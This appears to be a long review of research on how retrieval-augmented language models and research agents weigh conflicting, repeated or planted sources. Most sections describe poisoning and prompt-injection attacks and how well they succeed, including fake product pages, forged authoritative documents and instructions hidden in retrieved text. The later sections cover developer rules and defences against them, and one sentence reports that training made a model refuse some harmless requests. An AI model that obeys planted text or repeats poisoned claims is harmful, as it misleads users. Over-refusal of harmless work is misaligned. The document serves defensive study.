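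The effect of order also depends on the task. A capable model can find an answer anywhere in the list when only one document contains it, but when several sources support the same sentence, the model can cite whichever it reads first without making a mistake. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 2.1 points with position in the test by Li and colleagues. In the two-source experiment by Vishwakarma and colleagues, however, it nearly always cited the first-listed source first, with an odds ratio above 10,000 for being listed first. That result partly reflects the order in which a model works through its sources, and is little evidence of which source it treats as more reliable.

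Reasoning before answering also seems to reduce the effect of order. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 performed more evenly across positions with its reasoning mode on. They examined 65 questions on which reasoning had helped, and in 38% of them the model without reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents.

### When one of the sources is false

Most of these experiments on layout and order measure how often a model cites accurate sources or finds a correct answer. We can only infer from them how layout and order affect whether a model repeats false claims. When two pages agree, a model might cite the first one simply because it comes first, but it might compare them carefully when they conflict.

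*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question came with one web page supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it, and the models received both pages in both orders. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Correct page first | Incorrect page first |
|---|---|---|
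| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5% | 71.3% |
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6% | 81.5% |
| Average | 82.5% | 71.4% |

Every model did worse when the incorrect page came first, by 2 to 19 points. With no pages, the models averaged 82.4% accuracy. Adding both pages barely changed this average when the correct page came first, but lowered it by 11 points when the incorrect page came first.

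Including the correct page mattered more than its position. The average was 42.5% with only the incorrect page, and adding the correct page, even in second place, raised it by 29 points.

Reversing the order changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of each model's answers. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy barely moved even though at least one in nine of its answers changed, so many of those changes must have cancelled out in the average accuracy.

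*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also reports that models given documents both for and against their initial answer were less likely to abandon it when the supporting documents came first.

The models in the health experiment had to answer yes or no, so they couldn't reason first or tell the user that the pages disagreed. Larger models with reasoning might be less sensitive to order, as they were in the tests with a single correct document, but Han and colleagues did not test any. In FORGE, some models recommended an invented product far more often when the altered page came first than when it came lower down, though position may not fully explain this if that page was also the most relevant one.

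## Does the model weigh who says something, and how often?

When retrieved pages disagree, language models in tests usually favour a government agency over a social media user. But a second copy of a claim can outweigh this preference, even when the copy adds no new evidence.

### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster and colleagues invented both the facts and the sources, because a test with real newspapers would mix a model's view of newspapers in general with what it had learned about each one. They started from 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities, and changed one detail at a time to an equally plausible alternative, producing 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. For example, one table gave a woman's date of birth as October 1986 and another as August 1987. When the tables had no sources, the models chose the altered version between 48.7% and 53.6% of the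 time, so neither version had much of an advantage.

The researchers then attributed each table to a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media user. The agencies and newspapers belonged to fictional places, so no model could know their reputations. Thirteen open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had to answer a question about the disputed detail with a single letter, A or B. The researchers recorded the probability of each letter and measured how much it changed when they named the sources:

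source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

A positive value means that table A's source helped table A's answer more than table B's source helped table B's. Many models tend to pick a table because of its position, so the researchers tested every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Suppose a model favours whichever table comes first. Without sources, it gives the 1986 date a probability of 70% when that table is first and 30% when it is second. The researchers then attribute the 1986 date to a civil registry and the 1987 date to a social media user, and the probabilities rise to 76% and 40%. The source preference is the average of these 6- and 10-point increases, or 8 points in favour of the registry. The model's preference for the first table largely cancels out because it affects both probabilities in each subtraction.

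Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having no source. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above named people and social media users. The combined ranking across all models put government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals last.

A ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, naming a government agency as the source of one table moved the answer by 29.6 points when the other table had no source, but by only 3.4 points when the other table was attributed to a social media user. For this model, having any source mattered much more than having an official one. The wording of the test contributed to such source preferences. When the researchers removed the phrase "No source available" and the mention of sources in the instructions, the preference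 for agencies and newspapers weakened, and naming an individual helped in some models but not in others.

All 13 models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. To test whether the models were just favouring larger numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article numbers, and the preference disappeared. A person's age, gender and academic title had only weak effects.

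Asking a model which source it trusts does not reliably predict its behaviour. The researchers asked each model directly which source type it preferred in each of 15 pairs, giving 195 comparisons across the models. In 139 of them, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's behaviour but was stronger. In 38, the model significantly preferred one type when asked and the other when resolving a conflict.

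The evidence often can't settle these questions, and the best answer would then be to say so. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the models gave it an average probability of 12% or less, even when the sources were named. The other four gave it between 40% and 56%. The ranking of sources stayed much the same after the option was added.

These results come from tests that used tables and single-letter answers, with no reasoning beforehand. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and none is a large commercial model, so the exact ranking may not hold for current assistants.

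### A label can change the citation but not the answer

A source label can affect which passage a model cites without changing its answer. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) labelled each retrieved passage as written by a human or by a language model. They gave each question to Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 with ten passages, only one of which contained the answer, and measured how accurately the models cited that passage.

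The clearest test used passages written by people and varied only the labels. On a set of real Google questions, 57.4% of Llama's citations were correct when the useful passage was labelled "human" and the others "LLM". With the labels reversed, this fell to 45.7%. For GPT-4, it fell from 69.1% to 65.8%. The share of correct answers changed much less, from 78.4% to 80.8% for Llama and slightly in the opposite direction for GPT-4.

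The models favoured the "human" label even when it was false. This is compatible with the experiments by Tan and colleagues, in which models preferred machine-written passages, because those passages had no labels. A model can favour the style of machine-written text but still be put off by a label that identifies it.

### A majority or a copy?

Two independent reports of the same thing are better evidence than one, but a copy of the first report adds nothing. Suppose a forum post praising a kettle is three times as likely to appear if the kettle is good as if it is bad. Two independent posts would multiply the odds that the kettle is good by 9 (3 × 3), while a post and its copy would multiply them by only 3.

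To test whether models make this distinction, Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users in three arrangements. The table shows how far each arrangement moved the models' preference, on average, from a baseline in which each side had one source and one table.

| Support for the social media answer | Shift in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 33.9 points |
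| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |

The number of times a claim appeared in the prompt mattered far more than the number of sources behind it. When two users each had their own table, every model switched to the social media answer. When two users were named above a single table, the models still preferred the agency, even though the users were still in the majority. Showing one user's table twice, although one user is not a majority, reversed the preference almost as strongly as showing tables from two separate users.

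Repeating a table with no source could also make the model favor it over a single table with a named source. Repetition had a stronger effect when no table had a source, so the sources still had some influence. Schuster and colleagues compare this pattern to the illusory truth effect, in which people tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have encountered it before. The experiment doesn't show that the two effects have the same cause. Attention may be a simpler explanation, since a repeated claim gives the model more tokens from which to copy the same answer.

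Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition moved them back towards the agency, but usually not far enough. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table. The training compared the new model's answer probabilities with those of the original model:

loss = 0.2 × D(original, new without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original, new with repetition)

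In both terms, "original" means the original model's probabilities when nothing is repeated. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Training reduces the loss, so the new model learns to answer as if the repeated table had appeared only once.

This training, combined with an instruction to consider the sources' credibility, reduced the effect of repeating an unattributed table against a government source by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model also kept 72.5% of its original preference for a government source over no source. The training examples had contained only newspapers and named people, so what the model learned carried over to agencies and social media users.

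This training also made the model respond less to two different users with separate tables. That is a drawback in real retrieval, where independent confirmation would normally arrive this way. A model that discounts every repeated claim will resist copied posts, but it may also undervalue matching results from three laboratories that each tested the same kettle.

### One false document in a long investigation

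A research agent reads many pages and can search for confirmation, which might make it less vulnerable to a single unreliable source. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* with 100 research tasks. They wrote one false conclusion for each task and checked against authoritative records that it was false. One conclusion was about a nonexistent feature of a chemistry program. They then used DeepSeek-V4 Pro to generate documents supporting the conclusions, and kept 5,933 of the documents.

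The researchers added these documents to the search results of two open research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, without publishing anything online. Each agent ran on DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro in turn, which gave six combinations. A report counted as a failure only if it adopted the false conclusion. DeepSeek-V4 Pro judged the reports and agreed with human reviewers on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

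No report endorsed a false conclusion when the researchers added no documents. With one document available, an average of 54.7% did. This shows that the documents caused the errors, but the rate may depend heavily on the kind of claim. An agent would be unlikely to invent the same non-existent software feature by chance, and few real pages would explicitly deny that it exists. Many more pages would contradict a false claim about the boiling point of water.

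As in ordinary RAG, an agent failed when it retrieved a false document and then adopted its conclusion. With Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow retrieved at least one false document in 94% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 80.9% of those, for an overall rate of 76%. WebThinker with the same model retrieved at least one in 72% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 76.4% of those, for an overall rate of 55%. WebThinker did better with this model mostly because it retrieved false documents less often. With Qwen3.5-397B, the two agents retrieved false documents almost equally often, but WebThinker was less likely to then adopt the conclusion.

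### Famous names and formal papers

Zhu and colleagues varied the apparent publisher and the style of the documents separately. The publishers ranged from invented institutes that sounded world-renowned to obscure forums and blogs. The model that generated the documents had to write equally well for every publisher, so the main signals of authority were the publisher's name, the web address and the tone. The table shows the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion, with up to three false documents in each run.

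| Documents | Open agents (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority publisher | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority publisher | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority publisher | 46.2% | 8% |
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog article | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

The publisher comparison used documents styled as research papers, and the style comparison used documents from high-authority publishers, so the "high-authority publisher" condition in the first is the same as the "research paper" condition in the second.

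In the open agents, switching from a high-authority to a low-authority publisher reduced adoption by 14.8 points, and switching from a paper to a post reduced it by 23.5 points. Adoption was highest for papers and lowest for posts in all six combinations. But the papers also contained more detail and longer arguments than the posts, so part of the gap may come from how much evidence they appeared to contain.

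Blog articles did better than news articles, although newspapers ranked above individuals in the tests by Schuster and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the "blog articles" in the first comparison were informal pieces from prestigious institutions rather than the opinions of unknown individuals.

A low-authority publisher had a far stronger effect on Gemini Deep Research, which adopted the false conclusion in only 8% of reports. The researchers couldn't alter Gemini's search results, so they supplied the documents as local sources and left its web search on. The difference could come from Gemini itself or from how it received the documents.

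More recent models can also give more weight to official-looking evidence. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, kept the invented brand, the false claim and the number of planted pages the same, but presented the claim as a bare assertion in a personal or community post, within a guide or review, or on official-looking pages with apparent certifications, reports and customer feedback. The table shows how often some of the ten agents, given ordinary instructions, recommended the brand after encountering it.

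| Model | Personal post | Guide or review | Official-looking pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 43.8% | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| Average of all ten | 43.4% | 48.0% | 51.0% |

Eight of the ten models recommended the brand more often with the official-looking pages than with the personal posts. The other two, Kimi K3 and MiniMax-M3, recommended it slightly less often with the official-looking pages. Each rate comes from at most 120 questions, so small differences between columns could be due to chance.

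The agents' ability to explain what was wrong with the evidence fell more sharply. GPT-5.5 scored them from 0 to 2 on whether they recognised unverifiable claims or support that only appeared independent. The average fell from 1.02 with the personal posts to 0.33 with the official-looking pages. Bi and colleagues call this the "corroboration trap". Their three presentations differ in page type, amount of detail and apparent support, so the experiment can't separate the effect of corroboration from that of an official appearance.

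### Timing, rank and the missing check

The point at which a false document entered an investigation mattered more than its publisher or style. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, adoption averaged 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search results, 44.2% when they could appear in later ones, and 85.5% when the researchers added them to the last results before the agent wrote its report.

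An agent that sees a false claim early may still find better evidence or drop the claim from its notes, but one that sees it at the end has no searches left. The comparison with the middle stage is not entirely fair, though, because the researchers placed the late documents directly in the final results, while a middle-stage document appeared only if it was relevant enough to a search.

The position of the documents in the search results made almost no difference. Adoption averaged 66.2% when they were at the front, 65.5% when they were spread out and 64.5% when they were at the back. First place did matter in FORGE, where an altered page lower down had to compete with many pages about other brands. A research agent looking for a specific answer may use the document that supplies it wherever it is in the list.

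The agents adopted these conclusions even though the models behind them could identify the documents as misleading. Five models with access to web search, including the three that ran the agents, had each classified every document used as misleading. The researchers had revised or discarded any document that a checker accepted, so this doesn't mean that the models detect all false documents. But it does show that a model can reject a document when its task is to check it and then rely on the same kind of document when its task is to write a report.

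### Why repetition helps in some tests but not in others

The effect of repeating a claim ranged from very large to almost nothing.

| Study | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | A second copy of one of two conflicting tables | A shift of about 30 points towards the repeated answer |
| Luo and Chen | More pages with the invented brand, out of ten | A nearly steady rise in recommendations |
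| Zhu and colleagues, open agents | More documents with the same false conclusion | 54.7% with one, 61.0% with three, 58.3% with five |
| Zhu and colleagues, Gemini | More documents with the same false conclusion | 27% with one, 54% with three, then 50% to 56% |

The amount of competition could explain much of the difference. Schuster and colleagues started with one table for each answer, so adding a copy changed the balance from 1 against 1 to 2 against 1. In FORGE, the invented brand started with one page out of ten. Each further altered page replaced a real brand's page, so going from one altered page to three changed the balance from 1 against 9 to 3 against 7. Luo and Chen found that all six open models recommended the invented brand more often as the number of altered pages rose, and that the most vulnerable passed 50% with as few as three. They tested this only on digital products.

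Many of the false conclusions in the research-agent study had no directly competing answer. If only one document describes a new software feature, four more documents repeating its claim don't change which answer has the most support. Repetition also can't help much if the agent has already accepted the claim or never retrieves any of the documents.

Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the number of competing sources with the same models and questions. Competition also can't explain everything, since adding two documents doubled Gemini's rate on the same tasks. Gemini may have needed some confirmation before accepting a claim, or the extra documents may have made it more likely to open at least one.

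The number of pages making a claim is also a poor measure of how many people support it. The documents in the research-agent study named different publishers, but one model had written all of them from the same false conclusion. Readers likewise may not be able to tell from the text alone whether a real set of product reviews came from a dozen customers or one marketing firm.

### A name in the text and a record of where it came from

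A passage can name a respected institution without having any connection to it. Suppose the forum post about the Quellmar kettle attributes its praise to a national testing laboratory. Whoever wrote the post could have made that up along with the brand, so the model needs evidence both that the kettle is good and that the laboratory tested it.

The retrieval system can separately record the address from which it fetched the page. In this example, the record would show a forum, whatever the writer claimed about a laboratory, and the writer couldn't change it by editing the post. This recorded provenance differs from claimed provenance, which comes from the passage itself.

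Recorded provenance has limits too. A forum's address identifies the site, but not who is behind an account or whether several accounts belong to the same person. Anyone can register an address that resembles the name of a research institute. Even a correct record that a page came from a newspaper shows only where the claim appeared, since the newspaper may have quoted someone who was wrong. Luo and Chen's classification of sites addresses part of this problem by recording who can publish on each site instead of relying on how a page describes itself.

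The experiments on source preferences mostly don't test this distinction. Schuster and colleagues put the source in a heading above each table, and Abolghasemi and colleagues attached their labels to the passages. In both cases, the model received the label as text and could not check it. Zhu and colleagues gave their documents invented publishers and matching web addresses, as if a search tool had returned them. A forum user could copy an institute's name and the style of a research paper but could not give the post the institute's real web address. The measured effect of authority therefore applies most directly to someone who controls an official-looking website.

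To test whether a model treats a source named in a passage differently from one recorded by the retrieval system, researchers would have to put the same institution's name either in the passage or in a field that only the retrieval system can fill. If the model gave both equal weight, a false attribution in the passage would easily mislead it. Relying only on the recorded field would make the model harder to mislead this way, but it could still be wrong about a trustworthy site's claims.

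Publication dates raise the same problem because a page can state any date. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) tested models that re-order search results and found a bias towards recent material, which someone could exploit by giving a page a false date. A retrieval system can record when it first found a page, but that date is also only a rough guide to the age of the page's claims.

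Giving a model more information about its sources can make its answers less accurate. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) compared plain passages with structured ones, then added four kinds of metadata, including dates and confidence ratings. Adding more metadata lowered accuracy on every benchmark tested, and dates helped only with filtering by date. The structured format made the models' reasoning worse even without metadata. It may therefore be better to use some source information to select passages, before the generator reads them.

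## How do developers tell models to treat retrieved text?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave, and they train the models to follow them. Both companies are clear that a model should not follow instructions it finds on a web page, but they give much less guidance on when it should believe the information there.

### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the instructions a model might receive by authority. From highest to lowest, they are OpenAI's fixed rules (called root rules), rules that OpenAI can adjust, instructions from the developer who built the application, instructions from the user, and guidelines, which a model may set aside if the context suggests that the user wants something else. Web pages, search results, attached files and quoted text have no authority.

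A model should treat any instruction it finds in retrieved text as information. Suppose the forum post about the Quellmar kettle also contains an instruction to leave out every other brand. That instruction is a fact about the post, and the model has no reason to follow it.

Users can give retrieved text authority, sometimes without saying so. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally wants it to follow the project's instruction files. OpenAI therefore asks the model to ignore instructions clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and carry little risk, and check with the user before following any that could do serious damage. In other cases, the model should make its best guess and say what it assumed. OpenAI also trusts a file in the project folder more than one in a downloads folder, and writes that "a random web page should not be trusted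 at all".

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to what people intend (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions "fundamentally unchanged". The new version lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk, while the older one mentioned malicious websites only as one way a model might end up pursuing the wrong goal.

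The new version also has a section on using context, which includes earlier conversations, files and search results. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes its main principle, that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should weigh the benefit against the risk that the material is out of date or that it has misunderstood it. But most of the section concerns what the user wants, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes its subject as people's intentions and preferences.

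One of its examples does involve a claim that could be false. An agent pays a user's bills automatically. If a bill arrives with new bank details, the agent should check with the user before paying. It can spot the problem because it has the old details, and a mistake would cost the user money. A shopping assistant that encounters an unfamiliar kettle brand has no earlier record to compare it with.

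### Anthropic's reliance on judgment

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude should take instructions from Anthropic, businesses that build on its models, and users, and should treat instructions in documents, search results and other material as information. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but act on what the user has asked for.

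Anthropic says Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of poor-quality websites. It does not explain how to recognise such a website, which fits its general approach of relying more on judgment than on rules. Anthropic wants Claude to understand most situations so well that "it could construct any rules we might come up with itself".

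When Anthropic announced the constitution, it mentioned supplementary guidelines on particular subjects, including medical advice and connections to outside tools. These may include more detailed advice on retrieved text. Claude should generally put the guidelines ahead of broader ideas about being helpful, because they often contain knowledge that it lacks.

### Training a model to rank instructions

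A written ranking of instructions has no effect unless the model can apply it, and the form of the input makes this hard. The programmer Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the system joins everything into one sequence of tokens, and that models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source. OpenAI advises developers to put outside text in specially marked blocks, because it may otherwise be extremely difficult for a model to distinguish that text from the developer's instructions.

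Developers also train models to respect the ranking. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described an early version of this training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They produced examples in which a lower-ranked instruction either fitted the higher-ranked ones or conflicted with them. The model learned to follow the instructions that fitted. For those that conflicted, it learned to answer as if they weren't there:

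answer(question, passages with the order) → answer(question, passages without the order)

The researchers can easily produce the target answer because they know which sentence they added and can run the model without it. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo this way made it harder to manipulate, even with kinds of attack that the training had not included. It also made the model somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests.

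The same method does not transfer to false claims. Deleting an order leaves all of a passage's useful content, but deleting the praise for the Quellmar kettle helps only if the trainers know the praise is false. If they trained the model to answer as if no passage had made any claims, it would also ignore the consumer magazine. Training on claims therefore needs labelled examples of true and false passages, such as those Sun, Chow and colleagues used, and the model must learn to tell the two apart in subjects the examples didn't cover.

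Models' resistance to orders has continued to improve. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built to find remaining weaknesses, partly because its latest models had already reached the top of commonly used tests. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks on the ranking and 97.13% against indirect ones, which arrive through outside content. If these are the shares of attacks that the model resisted, about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with 287 in 10,000 indirect ones. Neither figure measures how often the model would believe a false passage.

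### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues proposed a way to measure this ability in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024). They wrote small, harmless tasks that leave a recognisable word in the answer. They put each task once among the model's instructions, where the model should carry it out, and once in the text that the model was supposed to process, where it should not. The score is

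separation = tasks carried out only as instructions / all tasks carried out as instructions

Suppose a model carries out 80 of 100 tasks when they appear as instructions, and 60 of those 80 when they appear in the data. It separated instructions from data in 20 of those 80 cases, so its score is 25%. The score excludes the 20 tasks it failed even as instructions, because otherwise a model could score higher by being less capable.

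None of the models tested, which are now old, scored high on separating instructions from data. Changing the prompt or training the models further either barely improved the separation or made the models less useful. *ASIDE* (2025), by some of the same researchers, changed the model itself by rotating the vectors of data tokens, so that every layer receives them in a different form from instruction tokens. This improved the separation without making the models less useful.

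A model could score 100% on this test and still repeat every false claim it reads, because the test only measures whether the model carries out tasks that appear in the data. The model should never carry out those tasks, but no rule that simple works for claims, since a model that rejected every claim would be useless for answering questions from search results.

### Obeying and believing

Rules about authority cover whose instructions a model should follow but don't settle which claims it should believe. A model that recommends the Quellmar kettle because the forum post praised it has still followed the rule to treat the post's contents as information.

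The order might even have helped the model. An honest kettle review has no reason to contain commands for a language model, so finding one is evidence against the rest of the page. That evidence is missing when a post only praises the kettle. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a user asks an assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but the page recommends changes that would weaken security. The assistant should suspect that someone has tampered with the page and ask the user before doing anything.

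OpenAI sometimes groups false claims with malicious instructions. In another of its examples, a developer asks the model whether a comment is spam. The comment promotes a cryptocurrency and includes a statement to language models that it isn't spam. OpenAI classifies this as a malicious instruction, although the comment only makes a false claim about itself. The model can reject that claim because the advertising is in the comment, but it would need information from outside a post to check the post's claim about a kettle factory.

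The 2025 version has some rules that do bear on belief, but they rank lower than the rule about orders.

| Rule in the 2025 version | Level | In the kettle example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore instructions in untrusted text | Root: nobody can override it | An order in the forum post has no force |
| Answer factual questions from reliable sources | User: an explicit instruction can override it | The magazine's test should count for more than the post |
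| Express uncertainty | Guideline: the context alone can override it | The answer should mention any doubt about whether Quellmar exists |

There are practical reasons for this order. Hardly anyone wants an assistant to follow instructions in strangers' web pages, but a novelist may want invented facts, and a developer may need short answers without qualifications. However, a developer who asks for a confident tone might remove the only sign that an answer relies on a single forum post.

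### A census and a search result

The sentence about not trusting a random web page appears in OpenAI's discussion of instructions. If it also applied to facts, a model could hardly use web search, and another of OpenAI's examples shows that the company doesn't intend this. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, the preferred answer is to search the web and report about 6.97 million in January 2025, citing Worldometer, a statistics website that uses United Nations data. OpenAI marks another answer, which gives 6.11 million and cites the 2022 national census, as a violation because it is probably out of date.

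The two figures differ by about 863,000, or 14% of the census figure. Paraguay's population could not have grown that much in two or three years, so the sources conflict. The preferred answer doesn't mention this. OpenAI meant the example to show when a model should search, not how to choose between sources, and the newer figure may be the better one. But a model that learned from this example would replace an official count with a more recent number from a website.

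The preferred answer names its source and gives a date, so a reader can look up both. A model could do the same when answering a question about a kettle.

### How sure is sure enough?

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which was published in 2024 and which Mowshowitz reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, already included expressing uncertainty among its default behaviours. The 2025 version ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before.

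Suppose the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and that the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right. The expected scores are:

- confident answer: 4p
- hedged answer: 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- no answer: 2

The confident answer scores highest when *p* is above 50%, and giving no answer scores highest when *p* is below 50%. Hedging never scores higher than both. But OpenAI also asks for more caution when a mistake would do more harm. If a confident wrong answer scores −4, as it might for a question about a drug dose, the confident answer has an expected score of 8*p* − 4, and hedging is best whenever *p* is between 50% and about 83%.

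The point values are invented, but any version of the calculation needs an estimate of *p*, which a poisoned passage can distort. The true probability that a Quellmar kettle exists is zero, but a model that has read a convincing post might estimate it at 90%. It would then answer confidently under both sets of point values, applying the guidance correctly to a wrong estimate. Ren and colleagues found something similar in their detector experiments, where poisoned answers looked more certain than clean ones.

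OpenAI's list of reasons for uncertainty includes missing information, outdated knowledge and unclear requests. The list has no separate entry for unreliable sources, although one of the phrases OpenAI suggests is "If my sources are correct."

### Is "use good judgment" enough to go on?

Developers have good reason to leave source reliability to the model's judgment. No list of trustworthy websites could cover every subject, and a source's reliability depends on the question. A forum may be the best source on how to repair an old kettle but a poor one on whether to buy a new one. A fixed rule would also be easy to exploit, since anyone who knew its criteria could write a page that met them.

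Models also have some of the judgment they need. Those tested by Zhu and colleagues could recognise planted documents when asked to check them, but often relied on such documents when writing reports. A general request for good judgment doesn't specify when to check a document. A more specific rule could, such as one requiring a second source before a model recommends a company it has never encountered.

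Examples could also make the general advice more useful, but the published ones are mostly easy. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in OpenAI's document because the considerations in each point to the same answer, so they offer little help with difficult cases. The older examples involving untrusted text have the same weakness. An alert reader would distrust both a page requesting a user's tax details and a wiki with instructions to switch off security checks. A harder example would be a well-written review of an unknown kettle, with plausible measurements but no second source to check them against.

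### Ready use or visible doubt

Developers have reason to want models to rely readily on search results. OpenAI asks its models to fill gaps in their knowledge from files and trusted outside sources before asking the user questions. A model that discounted search results would fall back on what it learned in training, which is little use for recent events, as ClashEval's news questions showed. Constant warnings would also be unhelpful. If an assistant attached the same caution to the magazine's test and the forum post, the buyer would learn nothing about which to trust.

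The argument for showing more doubt is that most people read only the answer, so they can't tell whether an unqualified recommendation rests on a laboratory test or a stranger's post. Assistants often repeat planted material without a warning, as they did in the data-void experiments. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI's new version requires a model to answer fully and correctly when asked how it used context. A buyer who asked where the Quellmar recommendation came from should therefore be told about the forum post, but only a buyer who was already suspicious would ask.

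These aims conflict less if the model describes its source instead of judging it. An answer could recommend the kettle that won the magazine's test and add that one forum user praises a Quellmar model, for which the search found no independent test. That answer would be accurate even if the Quellmar brand didn't exist. The models in FORGE often invented forum recommendations for a fake brand, which the developers' honesty rules already forbid. Describing the source would protect people less from a planted page on an official-looking website, because an accurate description might make the page's claim more convincing.

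## Which defences have been tested, and what do they cost?

Researchers have tried to stop false claims by re-ordering or removing passages, changing the generator's instructions, comparing the answers that different passages support, and checking the finished answer. The defences that stopped the most false claims often discarded many true ones too, and at least one did much worse once the attacker took it into account.

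### Putting controlled sites first

The mildest defence that Luo and Chen tried on FORGE changes only the order of the ten retrieved pages. A program sorts them by who can publish on each site. Editorial sites come first, then commercial sites, then user-generated ones, and pages from the same kind of site stay in the search engine's order. In the kettle example, the magazine's test would move ahead of the forum post.

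Sorting lowered the share of answers with the invented brand from 50.4% to 42.1% on the six open models. The share fell for every model, most of all for Ministral-3R (16.9 percentage points). Sorting needs no extra model calls, and the generator still receives all ten pages.

The average combines changes in both directions. Of 1,350 answers, 219 stopped recommending the fake brand and 106 started. The researchers had altered the first three search results regardless of the type of site, so sorting could move an altered page up or down. Judging by the mix of sites in those three positions, only about a third of the altered pages were on sites that the program recognised as user-generated. A stranger who wants to plant text would mostly have to use such sites, so sorting might work better against forum posts than it did in this test.

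However, sorting also pushes down honest forum threads, which are the best source for some questions. The program treats every site it doesn't recognise as commercial, so it would not move a planted page on an unlisted forum to the bottom.

### Filtering out suspicious passages

A filter removes passages before the generator can read them. One early approach looks for unnatural text by measuring its perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict:

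perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here *n* is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Garbled text scores much higher, so this filter can catch planted passages containing nonsense strings. But a fluent false review scores about as low as a fluent honest one. Xu and colleagues see this as a general problem, since many defences look for abnormal text while recent attacks use text that fits its surroundings.

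Newer filters combine several checks. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, placed three of them between the retriever and the generator:

- The first computes new embeddings with a different model, sorts the passages into three groups and keeps the largest group.
- The second looks for a structural pattern that PoisonedRAG passages share.
- The third has a language model answer the question from memory and removes passages that clearly contradict its answer. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

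The third check is slow, so by default it runs only when the first two disagree. The researchers tested the filter on 100 questions from each of three standard sets. They planted five passages per question and retrieved 50 passages. The generator was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced.

| Question set | Attacker's answer, no filter | Attacker's answer, TRIS | Correct, no filter | Correct, TRIS | Correct, no attack |
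|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 67% | 3% | 33% | 74% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 13% | 58% | 74% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 32% | 76% | 82% |

Accuracy on two of the datasets came close to its level without an attack. The gap was larger on HotpotQA, where an answer depends on several documents and losing one can make the answer wrong. The attention-based filter described earlier caused a similar loss of accuracy.

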